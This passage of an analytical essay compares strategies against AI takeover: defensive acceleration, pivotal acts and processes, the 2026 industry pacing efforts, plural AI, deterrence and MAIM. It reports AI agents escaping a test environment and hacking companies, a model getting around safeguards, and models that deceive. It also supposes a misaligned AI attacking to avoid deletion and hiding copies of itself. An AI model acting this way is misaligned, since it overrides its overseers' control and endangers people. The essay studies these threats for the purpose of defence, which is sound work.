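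Buterin admits that these measures would not stop mirror life or the mosquito-sized killer drones that appear in the scenario from 2029, though he doubts that an attack with either could succeed so suddenly and completely. He also thinks that an all-out biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous whatever people did. But defenders may not need to be sure of winning, because a high chance of partial failure might deter an AI that already holds a powerful position and so has a lot to lose.

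Whether deterrence works depends on how much the AI has to lose. Suppose a failed attack would leave the AI with nothing, and let *s* be the value of its present position as a share of the value it places on complete control. Attacking is the better choice only if the chance of success is greater than *s*. If the AI's position is worth 90 percent of complete control, a 15 percent chance of failure is enough to make it wait. If it expects its developers to delete it tomorrow, *s* is close to zero and almost no risk will deter it. Deterrence can therefore restrain an entrenched AI, but defenders would have to defeat a desperate one that attempts a blitz. Even an entrenched AI might only be waiting for better odds, so the defenses would have to keep improving.

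Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, answered many of these points. He agrees that a real conflict would probably be messier than the scenario, perhaps more like a war. But he expects power to have become too concentrated by then for a rival to put up the defenses, and he thinks a six-month lead would probably be too much to overcome. In the comments, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski objected that a superintelligence would probably find a better way to kill people than any humans can describe, so showing that the known ways might fail would prove little. General protections are less vulnerable to this objection than specific ones. Cleaner air, for example, works against pathogens that nobody has imagined, but only if the attack comes through the air.

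### Three preconditions

Buterin says that protecting whole societies, and not just a few enthusiasts, depends on three conditions. The first is that local authorities, whether human or AI, run physical security and do not all answer to the leading AI. He thinks this could go either way. Some countries have centralized police forces and others have local ones, but he says advanced AI will force all of them to change. Governments could take the easy course and all depend on one supplier, such as the American data-analysis company Palantir, or they could combine local development with open-source technology.

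The second condition is that the leading AI cannot hack everyone's defenses at once. Buterin believes computer security will eventually favor defenders, because developers will be able to find the flaws in their programs before releasing them. Local control would also help, because if cities run different systems, a flaw in one doesn't expose the others.

The third condition is that people still want to defend themselves. An AI that shaped what everyone reads could convince the public that there was no threat and that anyone who prepared for one was a criminal. Buterin hopes for less uniform media, and for AI assistants that run on people's own devices and are loyal to their owners. Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans for suspicious links and rumors on the user's phone, is a modest existing example. Buterin doubts that everyone would adopt such tools in time, but if the important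 decisions all fall within one election cycle, he thinks it may be enough for politicians, civil servants and certain programmers to have them. Kokotajlo points out that in this ending of AI 2027 nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so loyal assistants are not available.

The third condition probably matters most, because an AI that had won over the public would not need to break the other two. Voters or officials could put it in charge of the police and the computer networks. Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own scenario, running to about 2035, in which the misaligned AIs have gained the trust of political and corporate leaders but still fail to take over. He predicted that Buterin would struggle to explain who builds the protective tools before the leading AI begins to undermine them.

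### Armor the sheep or hunt the wolves

Buterin concludes that defense should rely more on "armor the sheep", which means making everyone harder to harm whoever the attacker is, and less on "hunt down all the wolves", which means finding and stopping dangerous actors. Finding every dangerous actor would take universal surveillance by one dominant power. In a world with several powers, each would see the others' attempts as a threat. A misaligned AI could also turn the surveillance against people, as it could with Bostrom's Panopticon, but it could do much less harm with protective equipment such as air filters.

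Kokotajlo wrote that this might be the only one of Buterin's policy conclusions he disagreed with. He would also prefer armor if he had the choice, but societies deal with murder by hunting murderers because giving everyone body armor is not feasible. He wants to decide case by case, and for superintelligence he thinks the best strategy is to make sure that the most powerful AIs at any time are trustworthy. Less powerful misaligned AIs might then be tolerable. Buterin had already conceded in *My techno-optimism* that defensive technology does not work in every domain and that nobody wants a world in which everyone must wear body armor.

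Hunting murderers works because most of them kill few people before the police catch them, and because the fear of prison deters others. An attack that killed most people, or disabled the police, would leave nobody to catch the attacker. Defenders would have to find such an attacker before the first strike, by watching either everyone or the few places where someone could build a dangerous AI. Kokotajlo favors international regulation of AGI development, which he compares to the UN Security Council, and he shares Buterin's worry about relying on a single dominant AI.

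The number of places to watch therefore matters a great deal, and it grows as training gets cheaper. Buterin expects that a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years. If he is right, society would need defenses in place by the time searching for dangerous AI stopped being practical. Supporters of central control cite the falling cost of training as a reason to start early, but it is also a reason to build defenses that do not depend on that control lasting.

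### Can defense succeed on the first try?

Buterin's optimism rests partly on history. He writes that one version of a civilization's technology often causes a problem that the next version fixes. London's smog killed thousands of people in 1952, and the city's air is now far cleaner. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to restrict the chemicals that were destroying it. Buterin stresses that these repairs took deliberate effort and that the market did not produce them by itself.

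But these defenses all came after the damage had begun, and the damage was slow enough to leave time for a response. If defenses failed the first time they faced a superintelligent attacker, and it took over, nobody would be free to learn from the failure and build better ones.

Many d/acc defenses are tested against smaller threats. Criminals attack computers every day, new viruses appear every few years, and scams are constant. Each attack shows people what to repair, and a filter installed against influenza will already be running when an engineered plague arrives. This is a good reason to prefer defenses with everyday uses. But such tests only partly prepare people for a misaligned AI, because everyday opponents are much weaker and a patient AI could study the defenses before it acted.

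People also have to act on what they learn. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long advocated stopping the development of superintelligence, asked why nobody had already built an AI that could talk people out of delusions brought on by AI. He added that even Covid had not ended research that makes viruses more dangerous. Buterin described similar inaction on pandemics, telling 80,000 Hours that work on new vaccines had stalled and that few buildings had clean air, although experts agreed on its value. He estimated that the neglected measures would cost governments at most about $5 billion. If a pandemic that killed millions did not lead governments to buy cheap protection against the next one, they seem unlikely to buy protection against an AI attack that has not happened yet.

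The shortage of time makes this worse. In 2025 Buterin wrote that the most compelling criticism of d/acc came from people who expected superintelligence within about six years. He had earlier answered that he gave some probability to five years, some to fifty and some to five hundred, so it made sense to do some work for each case. He also argued that anyone who wants to delay AI needs to know how to use the extra time, and that building defenses is a good use of it. He accepts that his case is stronger if superintelligence takes longer to arrive.

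### Who pays, and what exists

In a sympathetic commentary, *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Nielsen (2023) observed that Buterin had not specified how markets would have to change to produce d/acc technology. Markets tend to supply too little safety because people benefit from it whether or not they pay for it. Nielsen pointed to carbon pricing as the kind of change that might help. Decentralization makes the problem harder, since a company usually earns money by controlling something that others need.

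Buterin has worked on ways to fund such goods without a central planner. In one of them, deep funding, jurors answer narrow questions, such as which of two software projects contributed more to a third, and by how much. Competing AI models estimate the answers to the remaining questions, and the system gives most weight to the combination of models that best agrees with the jurors. A few careful human judgments can thus guide how money is divided among thousands of projects.

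The largest sum Buterin described came from a gift of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, that he received during the 2021 crypto boom. He gave much of it to CryptoRelief, a group responding to Covid in India, expecting it to raise $25 million at most, but it raised $470 million. CryptoRelief spent more than half on the emergency and on India's medical infrastructure. Another part went to Balvi, which funds work around the world on air filtering, ultraviolet light, vaccines and the early detection of epidemics. Balvi requires the projects to be open source.

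Private investors have taken up the idea too. In 2024 Entrepreneur First, a startup incubator, opened a program for defensive technology. It paid founders' living costs for 12 weeks in exchange for an option to invest $250,000 in each company.

By January 2025 Buterin could cite progress on open-source vaccines, zero-knowledge proofs in government identity systems, and the continued success of Community Notes, but the leading projects in most d/acc fields were still proprietary. It's hard to tell how much of this progress d/acc caused, since Community Notes existed before the program had a name. Buterin has noticed that when he publishes a proposal for Ethereum, people change perhaps 10 percent of what they do and redescribe the other 90 percent as part of his vision.

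In autumn 2026, Buterin's own work was mostly on the digital side. In October he described an experimental "paranoid mode" for AI agents, as Faridi (2026) reports in *Ethereum Co-Founder Vitalik Buterin Unveils “Paranoid Mode” Privacy Stack For AI Agents*. When a personal agent sends a question to a company's AI model, the software rewrites the question on the user's device, hides the connection and pays anonymously, so the company learns less about who is asking. A larger project, still being planned, would make Ethereum itself rely on mathematically checked code and on cryptography that quantum computers cannot break. Buterin expects that change to follow an upgrade due in 2027, according to The Block's *'It's really not just a blockchain anymore'* (2026).

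## Pivotal acts and pivotal processes

Defensive acceleration needs many people to work for years, and the defenses they build have to hold against every dangerous AI that anyone makes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks the first group with a powerful enough AI must instead take abrupt action, using it to stop everyone else from building a deadly one. He and his colleagues call this a *pivotal act*.

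### What makes an act pivotal

Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, defines the term as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The definition is deliberately strict because researchers are tempted to call their work pivotal when it only helps a little. The strictness has not worked very well because, according to the online post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, most people picked up the term from context and never read the definition.

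Arbital explains the idea with a deck of cards that contains a few aces. A black ace is a superintelligence that ruins the future, a red ace is one that turns out well, and dealing continues until an ace appears. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10 to 90 percent would be pivotal. A card that slowed the dealing by 1 percent would not be, and neither would one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 percent, though that would still be good. Curing cancer would not be pivotal either, because AI projects would continue as before.

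A pivotal act does not have to involve attacking anyone. In one of Arbital's examples, an AI copies the brains of fifty researchers into computers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed. Each would have about 27 years of thinking time per day to solve alignment. But most of the debate has been about acts that prevent other projects from building a hostile superintelligence.

### Why Yudkowsky thinks one is necessary

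Yudkowsky gives his reasoning in *AGI Ruin*, a list on MIRI's website of reasons to expect disaster. He supposes that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do so too. If the leader builds only a weak, harmless system, someone else will build a strong one. If all the big developers hold back, they only postpone the deadline, unless progress in both chips and algorithms stops worldwide. He concludes that while only one or a few groups have AGI, one of them must use it to stop the rest.

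That group would probably not know how to give an AI good aims in general, but it might be able to make one perform a single task safely. The question on Arbital is therefore which task would be enough to change the outcome and narrow enough to make the AI much safer to build. Yudkowsky would consider a system safe enough if it carried out the task with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people.

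His usual example of such a task is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that companies use to train AI. He doesn't recommend this, but uses it as a slight overestimate of the power the real task would require. He thinks an AI too weak to be dangerous could not do the task, because it could do little that people cannot already do, and people have not managed to stop all the other projects. He concludes that the AI must be dangerously capable and must work the first time. Plan C, in which careful companies use a lead to make one system safe, has the same problem if rivals are still building AI when that work is finished.

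Much of this assumes that people cannot stop the other projects without such an AI, which is partly a claim about politics. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, challenged this assumption in two posts in 2022.

### The harm in planning one

Critch agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that a careless project probably would if the world let such projects continue. But he denies that the group with the first safe AGI must therefore shut the others down itself.

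In his first post, he asks readers to imagine hiring for an institution that plans to do so by hacking, sabotage or threats. It would need people who can tolerate an adversarial attitude toward everyone else, and such people would make poor partners for other institutions. As the staff grew, anyone who expressed an outsider's opinion might look like a traitor. Executives would have reason to fear employees willing to break into other companies for the greater good, since one of them might leave with a copy of the AI and use it against the institution. Once the institution had a powerful system, the staff would feel pressure to use it before a rival could stop them.

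Competitors would hear of the plan from people who changed jobs. Fearing for their property and perhaps their safety, they would race harder to act first. The plan would make the world more dangerous before anyone had an AGI to carry it out, and even if nobody ever did. Critch had met at least a dozen people who seriously supported the idea, though he knew of no leading company that had adopted it.

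A commenter on his second post argued that the developers' attitude hardly matters, because a group with an aligned AGI would ask it what to do, and the AGI would talk them out of a bad pivotal act or into a good one. This may be true of the final decision, but the fear and haste come earlier, when nobody has an aligned AGI to consult, and haste makes it less likely that anyone will get one.

Critch instead wants developers to win over people outside the industry. He thinks that long before AGI, a company will probably build systems with abilities that neutral, influential people had thought impossible. Once those people have seen the systems, they can help write and enforce rules. Critch thinks humanity should have ways to destroy hardware quickly, for instance if an AGI escaped onto the internet, but he doesn't want AGI developers to plan them.

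### The "AI immune system"

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch (2022) proposes bringing about the same kind of large change through a *pivotal process*, which consists of many acts by many people and institutions instead of one act by a single actor. His example is an "AI immune system". The whole internet, including satellites and connected household devices, becomes much more secure, and a network of electromagnetic-pulse emitters stands ready to destroy the electronics of any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI.

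Critch calls this a simplified example and asks readers to assume that it would make humanity safe. He suggests that several states and companies could divide the work of designing, building and installing the emitters. The comparison below shows the two ways of doing it, with plausible actors filled in for the rest.

| Step | As a pivotal act | As a pivotal process |
|---|---|---|
| Secure networks and devices | One laboratory's AI rewrites everyone's software | Manufacturers and network operators each fix their own |
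| Design and build the emitters | The laboratory | Several companies |
| Install them | The laboratory, with or without permission | Each state, on its own territory |
| Decide which computers are running rogue AI | The laboratory | Critch does not say |
| Fire the emitters | The laboratory | Critch does not say |

Yudkowsky replied in the comments under Critch's post, mostly about the last two steps. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, what violence they would use against countries that refused, and whether the resulting world dictatorship would stay friendly to its citizens. He wrote that he had chosen the example of burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening such measures are. He thought Critch's proposal sounded milder because it was vague.

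Other commenters discussed whether anyone could build the detector. One, who works on hardware and software systems, sketched a design in which many machines inspect network traffic but can send only simple, fixed-format alerts to an isolated supervisor. A person would check each alert before the system fired. This would make the system hard to hijack, but it could still fail to recognize a rogue AI, because nobody knows exactly what to look for. Another commenter pointed out that a crude detector would shut down harmless computers or miss dangerous ones, while a precise one would need updates as AI changed, and a rogue AI could attack the people who wrote them.

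Yudkowsky is right that the immune system is not a politically ordinary measure, because somebody would have to inspect most of the world's computers, like Bostrom's Panopticon for machines. Dividing the steps still makes a difference. If each state controls only the emitters on its own territory, nobody can switch off the whole world's computers, and a false alarm in one country does less damage elsewhere. But the process has no way to stop a rogue AI running in a country that refuses to take part.

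### Slow committees and heroic moves

Yudkowsky's colleague Rob Bensinger, also commenting on Critch's post, welcomed pivotal processes as an option but objected to making pivotal acts shameful to discuss. He expects AGI to destroy the world within a few years of its invention unless someone completes a pivotal act or process first. He also expects careful projects to already be slower than careless ones, and every added partner or approval to slow them further. He recalled that American regulators blocked Covid tests early in the pandemic, which reduced the harm that tests could do but caused much more harm through the lack of testing.

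His objection is strong against a process that only careful developers join, but weaker against rules that bind everyone, because those rules slow careless projects too.

Another commenter thought that talk of pivotal acts pushes people toward sudden, dramatic moves. The definition excludes, for example, a program that would probably persuade a fifth of AI developers each year to take safety seriously. Critics of the term also compare AI with a nuclear power plant, which engineers make safe mainly through many layers of protection. Armed police could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room, but nobody plans reactor safety around such raids.

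Bensinger thought that if anything saved the future, there was a 2 to 5 percent chance it would be a pivotal process. The other commenter gave planned pivotal acts about the same chance of being the solution.

### What a process needs in order to finish

The chance that many modest steps will succeed together depends on whether all of them are necessary or any one is enough. If a process needs five independent steps and each has an 80 percent chance of success, the whole process has only a 33 percent chance. But if any one of five independent measures would be enough, and each has a 20 percent chance, the overall chance is 67 percent.

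An attacker may have to get past every layer of a layered defense, whereas one developer who breaks an agreement not to build dangerous AI can undo the restraint of the rest. A process that relies on such an agreement has to include every developer who could build the dangerous system, and others must be able to check that they comply. The process must also be in place before anyone builds that system, and people disagree about how much time that leaves.

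Yudkowsky's point about deadlines adds another requirement. If restraint only postpones the danger, the process is pivotal only if people use the delay to solve alignment or set up lasting controls.

### The calls to pace AI in 2026

In 2026 AI companies and their employees began asking for ways to slow AI development together, and some of that year's events resemble the process Critch hoped for. In April Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model had found and exploited security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), this prompted the Trump administration to act as a gatekeeper for the industry. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two companies. Critch had imagined companies deliberately showing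 outsiders what their systems could do, but OpenAI did not intend this incident.

A week later, employees of competing companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the signatories included senior executives. In the text, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the signatories wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for slowing down together, but did not call for an immediate slowdown. Mowshowitz also reproduces a count from the first evening, which put the signatories at about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google's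 and DeepMind's.

On September 3, five state legislators who sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California asked the laboratories for a jointly negotiated plan that outsiders could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). Nine days later, the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

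Anthropic's chief executive had proposed a plan that week in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Every leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else, but it could not carry out the rest of the plan alone.

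These events fit Critch's criteria for how a pivotal process should work fairly well. Many institutions took part, the changes came piecemeal, and none of the proposals involved sabotaging a competitor. The proposals did raise some alarm about who would be in charge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company was winning the race while he proposed rules for it, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that the United States should keep its export controls while it negotiates with China. Chinese officials could reasonably see this as a plan to stay ahead of them.

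The outcome is much further from what Critch described. On November 30, Anthropic said it had delayed the initial training of its next model until at least January. It also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research on improving later ones (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one got around security safeguards. These delays are voluntary and short. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as Anthropic's own (Parekh, 2026, *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). For now, the companies have done little more than slow development.

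AI developers also haven't agreed on what to limit. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described to employees three proposals that the industry had discussed, and The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* stressed how hard it would be to get every leading developer to accept one. Amodei's proposed waiting period would limit how fast AI may improve itself. Lotz reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, instead proposed evolving limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Inspectors would find it much harder to measure intelligence beyond their own than to count the days in a waiting period.

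Amodei writes that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, because today's models, unlike those of 2023, can already deceive and cheat in ways researchers can study. Yudkowsky doubts that such study would be enough. In *AGI Ruin* he guesses that around half of the alignment problems of superintelligence will appear only after AIs have begun to fake good behavior. If he is right, pacing would need to last until researchers could find those problems safely, which might take much longer than two years.

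Some of Yudkowsky's colleagues at MIRI now propose a plan that takes the form of a pivotal process. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues want states to halt dangerous advances in AI by treaty while people keep using today's safe applications. This comes closer to meeting Yudkowsky's demand that progress stop everywhere, and it relies on many governments instead of one laboratory. Like the immune system, it would still have to deal with countries that refuse to join.

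## A balance of power among many AIs and states

A treaty to halt dangerous AI works only if nearly every capable state joins and complies. A balance of power needs less agreement, because each member has its own reasons to stop any other from dominating. Some supporters want that balance to be among billions of people with powerful AI, while others want two or three governments to hold each other in check and keep the most dangerous systems from everyone else.

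### The case for plural AI

In *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, Ramez Naam argues for "plural AI", with powerful AI in as many hands as possible. He contrasts this with a "Singleton" world, in which the most trustworthy people happen to build superintelligence first and everyone's safety depends on how well they designed it. He expects accidents and malicious use in a plural world, as with the printing press and the internet, but thinks people would be better off on the whole. He argues that concentrated power caused some of the last century's greatest catastrophes, while the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments. He therefore puts the burden of proof on those who want a singleton.

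In the November 2026 interview *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (Naam, 2026), Naam adds that he thinks frontier AI is not a natural monopoly, a market that one supplier ends up serving alone. He worked at Microsoft for thirteen years and saw how an operating system keeps its customers. People buy it because their programs run on it, and programmers write for it because people have it. Customers are much less tied to a language model, since a firm that dislikes one can usually send the same requests to another. Naam thinks competition among several companies with closed models is far less risky than a single laboratory, and that open-weight models further reduce the chance of monopoly.

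But easy switching doesn't make models cheap to build. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal considers what happens if AI development keeps requiring colossal amounts of energy, computing power and money, and if AI can also help improve AI faster. The gap between leaders and followers could then widen until the followers can never catch up. Customers might still switch freely, but only between the two or three remaining suppliers.

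Naam argues that broad access to AI improves safety by giving defenders the tools to secure their own systems. He would also like developers to use their AIs to check each other's. A competitor has a commercial reason to look for flaws that a developer has missed or would prefer not to mention, and a model trained elsewhere may detect problems that the developer's own model misses. How much such an audit can find depends on the auditor's access. An auditor who can only send questions to a model sees only its answers, and a misaligned system that was hiding its aims would give good ones. To search for hidden aims, an auditor needs the model's weights and preferably its training records, which companies guard from competitors. Anyone can examine the weights of an open-weight model, but nobody can withdraw the model if it fails the audit.

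Naam says he would change his mind if he believed that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. Two weeks after Naam's interview appeared, Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave a forecast in another interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). Unless development slows, he sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year.

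Naam could answer that a forecast is still hypothetical, but the proof his rule requires might come too late, just as defenses built only after an attack might. The permanent worldwide tyranny he fears has never happened either, although smaller tyrannies have shown what it might be like. For both dangers, the best available evidence comes from lesser cases.

A reader of Naam's essay objected that diversity is not automatically good, giving the example of a variety of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Whether AI is more like those weapons or the printing press depends on how well people can defend themselves against someone who misuses it.

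### The security dilemma

Jervis (1978) argues in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that countries that all want peace still arm against one another, partly because many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Homeowners can put bars on their windows without threatening their neighbors. But the large navy Britain needed to protect its shipping could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, so those countries had reason to fear it whatever the British intended.

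Jervis quotes a British memorandum of 1903 about a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, Britain would gain a defensive advantage, and if only Russia did, Russia would gain an offensive one. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and the money would be wasted, but Britain would not be at a disadvantage. The memorandum therefore favored building. Jervis points out that it never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build. The same reasoning could lead two governments into a race for superintelligence.

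According to Jervis, the strength of the security dilemma depends largely on whether attack or defense has the advantage, and whether others can tell preparations for one from preparations for the other. The first factor affects how arms races develop. If one dollar of defense cancels two dollars of offense, a country can restore its safety for $50 million after its neighbor spends $100 million on weapons. If the neighbor feels threatened by that, it needs only $25 million to respond, so the race soon ends. If it takes two dollars of defense to cancel one of offense, the responses grow to $200 million and then $400 million. Attacking first also becomes attractive, because whoever waits has to fight from the weaker position.

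Mistaken beliefs about the balance between offense and defense can do as much harm as the balance itself. By 1914, trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage, but European leaders remembered Bismarck's quick victories and thought that whoever moved first would win. Jervis argues that if the generals had known defenders had the advantage, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory, giving diplomats more time. The belief that the first country to build superintelligence will win everything could likewise start a race or an attack, even if it is false.

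Jervis combines the two conditions into four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Preparations look the same** | Peaceful states arm and strike like aggressors. Europe before 1914 came close. | States still worry one another, but can usually all be fairly safe. Most of history looks like this. |
| **Preparations look different** | Aggression can pay, but others get some warning. | Peaceful states have no reason to acquire offensive weapons, and aggressors reveal themselves. |

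General-purpose AI seems to belong in the top row. A data center looks the same from a satellite whether its models are used to design vaccines or plan cyberattacks, and one model can do both. The equipment that Buterin favors for defensive acceleration fits the bottom row much better, since air filters, for example, can't be used to attack a country. Such equipment might reduce suspicion between rivals as well as protect people.

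But even clearly defensive equipment can make attacking safer. Jervis notes that criminals can wear bulletproof vests, and that Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defenses to cover its troops. A government that had put filters in all its buildings might be less afraid to release a plague. This is a reason to share designs for defensive equipment widely, as Buterin wants to, so that no country is protected alone.

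Nuclear weapons show that peace doesn't always require effective defense. Jervis observes that nobody can block a nuclear attack, but attacking makes no sense because the attacker expects to be destroyed in return. As long as both sides can strike back, they get most of the benefits of strong defenses. Security is fairly cheap, and neither side needs to strike first in a crisis. Shielding cities then becomes an offensive move, because a country protected from retaliation would be free to attack. An AI that could not be punished would be equally free to attack.

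### The attacker's dilemma

After its bomb nearly killed Margaret Thatcher in a Brighton hotel in 1984, the Irish Republican Army declared that it had to be lucky only once, while she would have to be lucky always. Computer security specialists call this the defender's dilemma. One of them, Richard Bejtlich, pointed out in 2009 that intruders have a dilemma too, because the defender needs to notice only one sign of their presence. Another, David Bianco, called this the attacker's dilemma. An operation that takes more steps, causes more damage or involves more people gives defenders more chances to notice it, and anyone involved may talk.

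Deterrence then depends on what the attacker stands to win and lose. Let *G* be the gain from an attack that succeeds unnoticed, *L* the loss if defenders detect, stop and punish it, and *p* the chance that they do. The attacker can expect to gain (1 − *p*) × *G* and to lose *p* × *L*. The attack does not pay when

*p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*).

If an attacker gains 1 from an undetected attack and loses 10 from a detected one, a chance of detection above about 9 percent is enough to deter the attack. If the gain is 10 and the loss is 1, defenders have to catch about 91 percent of attacks.

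Suppose an attack takes ten separate steps and defenders have a 5 percent chance of noticing each one. They then have about a 40 percent chance of noticing at least one step. That would deter an attacker who risks losing 10 to gain 1, but not one who risks losing 1 to gain 10. Defenders can also strengthen deterrence by making success less valuable, for instance by keeping any one system from controlling too much, or by making the punishment more severe. Keeping their detection methods secret may also help, since an attacker who cannot estimate the chance of detection has to allow for it being high.

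The formula restrains only an attacker who calculates and, like the entrenched AI that Buterin hopes to deter, has something to lose.

Superintelligence may break the formula's remaining assumptions, which are that the victims survive the attack, can punish the attacker, and can watch the places where an attack might begin. A superintelligent AI might first hide some of its resources and copies of itself, perhaps in factories underground or in space. Retaliation could then destroy only part of what it had, so *L* would shrink. If *L* fell from 10 to 0.1 while *G* stayed at 1, the chance of detection needed to deter the AI would rise from 9 percent to 91 percent. Detection would also become harder, because the AI would need no human accomplices who might talk and could invent weapons that nobody was looking for.

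This objection is very strong if an AI has already hidden its factories, but weaker if it still has to build them, because digging, launching rockets, and obtaining chips and electricity are conspicuous, at least to defenders who know to look. The attacker's dilemma may therefore hold while AIs are roughly as capable as people and fail later. A balance might last longer if its members used that period to agree that nobody would build superintelligence, and had their AIs help enforce the agreement. If AI improves itself quickly, that period may be short.

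### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known plan for keeping the balance between states depends on stopping an AI project before it lets one state dominate. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They expect that if a state makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project. The sabotage could begin with covert interference in training and escalate to cyberattacks on power supplies or, in the extreme, missile strikes on data centers. If every state expects this, none has much reason to make such a bid.

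The plan is relevant to misalignment as well as conquest. If a reckless project succeeds, its owner can dominate its rivals, and if the owner loses control of the AI, those rivals may suffer along with everyone else. This gives a foreign government a selfish reason to stop a dangerous project that the project's own government cannot or will not stop.

To make the threat less likely to cause a war, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states tell one another in advance how they would escalate, place large data centers far from cities, and allow enough inspection to show that ordinary AI services are harmless. They use the same reasoning to argue against an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, since China would see the project and respond.

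The balance covers only a few states because few have the intelligence services and weapons to find and stop a rival's project. Hendrycks and colleagues combine it with *nonproliferation*, which means keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would track advanced chips, protect model weights from theft, and require safeguards that keep AI systems from helping people make weapons. As the attacker's dilemma shows, deterrence needs this addition because a terrorist group may have almost nothing to lose, while a state has its cities, trade and government. Naam would object to much of the plan because it lets a few governments decide who may have powerful AI.

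Most of the critics' doubts concern the comparison with nuclear weapons. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* points out that the plan depends on governments being able to recognize some level of AI progress as it approaches, and on smarter-than-human AI really being prevented by stopping a project at that point. MIRI's Yudkowsky accepts the use of force, and wrote in *TIME* in 2023 that the members of an international moratorium should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. But a moratorium can limit computing power, which is easier to measure than the approach of superintelligence.

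Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that a rival's progress is harder to observe than MAIM's designers assume. Seismometers can detect a nuclear test from another continent, but an improved training method might leave no trace outside the lab. Governments could therefore miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one, and a mistaken attack would be especially serious between nuclear-armed countries.

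Wildeford is also skeptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. One reason for doubt is that sabotage destroys only a project, which its owner can start again, whereas nuclear retaliation destroys a country. Under the formula, if a government values dominance at 10 and would lose 1 from a wrecked data center, fear of the loss will deter it only when rivals would catch at least 91 percent of attempts. Sabotage therefore has to work mainly by stopping projects from succeeding, and rivals would have to repeat it for as long as anyone kept trying. It may also become harder over time, since the threat gives every state a reason to hide its data centers, spread them out or put them underground.

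Hendrycks and Khoja's *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) answers critics of MAIM by restating the plan's central claim that no superpower would remain passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an unbeatable advantage. Threats of sabotage are likely whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy, and rules could make them less dangerous. This is a good argument for settling the rules early, but it doesn't show that the threats would prevent superintelligence, because a government may be willing to attack and still not know when or where.

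### Which balance restrains a misaligned AI?

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a balance between states, which at present has two main members. Segal reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's computing power in clusters of AI chips, and China had 15 percent. Europe, India, Japan and others hope to become less dependent on both, but Segal doubts that they can if development stays so expensive.

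Rivalry between states can make AI less safe. Christiano says in his interview with Patel that AI companies should pause algorithmic progress until they can secure their weights and research secrets. Otherwise China could steal a superintelligence while it was still improving itself, and American companies would then be unable to slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. Such a theft would make the two states more equal in power, but it would also make takeover by a misaligned AI more likely.

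The balance of power among AI companies also involves governments. Segal writes that American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government spent about $3.3 billion on nondefense AI research in fiscal 2025. The leading companies also understand their systems better than regulators do. The balance between these companies and the government is unsettled. In a dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk while the armed forces were still using its model. Competition can keep one company from dictating terms to everyone, and it gives employees and customers alternatives. But a company that discovers that a competitor's model has escaped has no authority to shut the model down.

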